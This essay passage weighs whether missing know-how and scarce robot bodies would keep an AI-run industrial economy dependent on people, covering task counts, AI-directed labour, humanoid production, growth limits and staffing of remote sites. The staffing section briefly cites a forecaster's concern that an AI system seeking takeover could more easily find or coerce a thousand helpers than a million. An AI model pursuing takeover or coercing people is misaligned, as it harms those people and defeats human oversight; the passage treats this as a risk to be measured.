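1. Take the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.
2. Work out the mix of industries for an economy that replaces its workers with robots and chips and puts its output into growth. The result is mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry, with almost no consumer goods or services.
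3. List the occupations in those industries, and use O*NET, a US database of jobs, to split each one into activities.
4. Weight each activity by the number of people who do it, and classify it by what a machine would need in order to take over.

| Kind of task | Share of the work | What would replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no body, or is no longer necessary | About 53% | Software, or nothing |
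| Driving or operating a machine | 6% | Sensors and an AI driver |
| Looking, measuring or reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a small mobile robot |
| Manual work | 33% | A robot that can move and handle things |

About half of the manual work takes place in factories, 32 per cent outdoors and 18 per cent in maintenance and repair. Maintenance and repair therefore makes up about 6 per cent of all the labour counted. He guesses that today's robot bodies would be unable to do a few per cent of tasks even with AGI in control, mainly working by feel where nobody can see, routing floppy cables and the most delicate handling.

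He doesn't think tacit knowledge is a special obstacle. Office workers depend on it too, so an AI system that could do every remote job would already have to be good at acquiring it. Many copies of the system could learn at once, and the owner could copy whatever they learned. He also suspects that less know-how is missing from the world's text and video than people suppose, but defers that argument.

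The first point is reasonable but incomplete. New accountants, like new mechanics, have to learn which unwritten rules matter. But an AI system could learn the accountant's rules from messages and documents, whereas it would need to practise on a machine to learn how a particular bolt feels just before it snaps. Even a system that is good at learning such things still has to learn them, and how long that takes depends partly on its access to the equipment.

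In his count, he also assumes that AGI could diagnose faulty machines, because diagnosis is a cognitive task, even though it was the most valuable part of the copier technicians' work. This assumption fits his question, which was whether the right bodies would be available once AGI existed, but it means that the 53 per cent cannot be used to judge what machines can do now.

Occupational databases also leave out whatever nobody has put into words, which is their most basic weakness for this purpose. A single entry about repairing machinery covers both a routine belt change and an unusual fault that takes two people four hours to fix. Weighting activities by the number of workers also doesn't account for how much time each one takes or how much production stops when it goes wrong.

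Splitting jobs into activities can also make automation look easier than it is. A mechanic on one visit might look up a drawing, read a gauge and replace a pump. The count treats these as three separate activities, but even if the first two were automated, someone would still have to drive to the site to replace the pump.

American data is also limited because most of the world's leading chips are made in Taiwan, so a survey of US jobs can include few of the technicians Lee has in mind.

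Researchers can sometimes check this kind of data against later events. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) matched two earlier sets of automation scores to American employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. Nobody can check Binder's task count that way yet, because it assumes a kind of AI that he says doesn't exist. I think the count is still useful as a rough list of where bodies would be needed, and that the 6 per cent in maintenance and repair deserves more attention than its size suggests.

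### AI-directed human labour

An AI system that knew how to do a repair but had no robot could tell a person what to do. Davidson and Hadshar call this AI-directed human labour in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) and expect it to come before fully automated factories. Workers would carry phones or wear devices with cameras and microphones, so the AI system could watch them work and give instructions in real time. It could also coordinate many workers on one project and find ways to improve a whole factory.

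Having an AI system direct an ordinary person helps to separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of physical ability, because the AI supplies the knowledge and the person supplies the body. Remote control in the mines was the reverse, a rough test of the machine's body in which an expert supplied the knowledge.

| Who decides what to do | A robot does the work | A novice does the work |
|---|---|---|
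| An expert | Tests the robot's body and sensors | Tests what the expert can put into words |
| An AI system | Tests both body and knowledge | Tests mainly the AI system's knowledge |

If an AI system could guide a novice through finding and fixing a fault in a pump but couldn't fix the pump with a robot, the likely problem would be the robot's body or its control. If the novice also failed but an experienced mechanic succeeded, the AI system would seem to lack something the mechanic knew.

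The separation isn't perfect, because a novice brings a lifetime of practice with ordinary objects. Most adults who are told to tighten a fitting until it is snug can make a fair attempt, so the AI system doesn't need data on what snug feels like. Some skills also take months of physical practice, however good the instructions are. A novice might therefore fail at welding even if the AI system can explain everything about it that a person could put into words.

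Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct workers could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply factors of about two for more productive workers, three for better-run companies and two for office workers moving into manual jobs, then round the result from twelve to ten. They openly acknowledge that the estimate is uncertain. The factor of three seems especially doubtful, since well-run companies may owe part of their advantage to better machines, which an AI system can't provide by giving advice.

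Lee, the forecaster who raised the problem of know-how, agrees that this stage would come first. He thinks an AI system with willing human workers could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. If he is right about the order, know-how isn't the last obstacle to self-sufficient AI.

The shortage of robot workers would be serious. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The first limit on making more is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The paper's calculation uses six planetary reducers per humanoid, and factories make about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any.

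Denain and Rivière also considered what would happen if robots suddenly became useful and demand soared at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. How many robots that would put to work depends on how long each one lasts:

robots in use = robots made per year × working life in years

At a production rate of 5 million robots a year, the number in use would level off at 25 million if each lasted five years and at 5 million if each lasted one. The worn-out elbows that concern Lee could therefore matter as much as the number of factories.

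### How much growth a little human work allows

Binder argues that people wouldn't hold up growth much if machines did nearly everything else. If only one task in 20 still needed a person, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. More generally, the limit is:

largest possible growth in output = *s* / *r*

Here *r* is the share of today's labour that each unit of output still needs, and *s* is the share of all workers who can do the remaining tasks. Binder's calculation sets *s* to 1, meaning everyone can do them. The table is illustrative, and its last column assumes that only one worker in five can do them.

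| Work left to people | If every worker can do it | If one worker in five can |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5-fold | No growth |
| 5% | 20-fold | 4-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 20-fold |

If output doubled every year, it would take a little over four years to grow 20-fold, but only two to grow 4-fold. Tacit knowledge affects *s* because nearly everyone can help if the remaining work is carrying boxes, but very few people can if it is finding faults in etching machines.

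The remaining work is unlikely to require an average level of expertise. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that when machines take over an occupation's simpler tasks, the rest of the job demands more expertise and fewer people can do it. When machines take over the most complex tasks instead, more people qualify for what is left. The robots now in factories mostly do simple jobs, which would make *s* small. AI-directed labour would have the opposite effect, by letting an ordinary worker do a specialist's job.

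An economy in which people do 1 per cent of the work might grow enormously, but if that 1 per cent is essential and all the people die, the economy stops. Lee expects industry to stay in this position for a long time, with robots doing 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and companies hiring people for the rest.

### Someone on call at every site

Cotra suggested that a large AI population might eventually need only thousands of people, supported by millions of robots. Lee thought it would need far more people, because the work that machines can't do is spread around the world. If industry needs a material from a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be there, ready to do that work.

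Nobody seems to have counted the sites involved, so the figures below are assumptions. Covering one post around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. If each site needs two people on duty at all times for safety, it needs a staff of about ten.

| Number of sites | People on call at every site | One crew for every ten sites |
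|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 1 million |

Better robots wouldn't necessarily reduce these numbers. If the two people on duty spent eight hours a week on repairs, they would be working for only about 5 per cent of their shifts. Even if better robots halved the repairs, the site would still need ten people unless it could wait for someone to arrive from elsewhere. Spare machines and swappable modules would help by letting the site keep running while it waited.

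Missing knowledge would increase the number of people needed. A site that needed a mechanic, an electrician, an instrument technician and a hydraulics specialist on duty would employ 20 people. If an AI system gave good instructions, any two capable adults on duty might be enough, which would reduce the staff to ten.

Thousands of people would be enough only if the supply chain had very few sites or if crews could travel between them. Lee's guess of tens of millions would require a few million sites with ten people each, or fewer sites with more people. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole chain and track how many people it needs over time, because an AI system trying to take over could more easily find or coerce a thousand helpers than a million.

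### Broader forecasts

Most AGI forecasts are of little use for mines or repair shops, because their definitions of AGI leave out physical work. One exception is *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus. According to a copy of the criteria on Mantic, the system must pass several tests, including assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. It can use any suitable robot body, and one successful demonstration is enough.

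When about 1,400 people had answered, the median forecast was late 2031. Building a model car tests how well a robot handles small parts. But a kit comes with complete parts and written steps, so building one tests little of the know-how that nobody has recorded. The test also doesn't require the robot to find a fault, work for a month or cost less than a person.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that outperforms top professionals in "primarily non-physical" occupations, so the system need not be able to do mainly physical jobs. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if that happened. Together these figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

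The expert panel's forecast about office work isn't a forecast of when industry could run without people, but it gives some idea of how unusual Cotra's view is. She expects machines to be able to run mines, fabs and power plants alone by early 2036, well before the typical panelist expects them to master office work.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids and the share of chip and power production that machines take over. Lee would look mainly at whether humanoids become cheap and easy to repair. If robotics advances quickly but companies build few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that specialised machines still need people beside them. Cotra would count progress by any kind of machine, so news of a highly automated fab could make each of them more confident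 in their own view.
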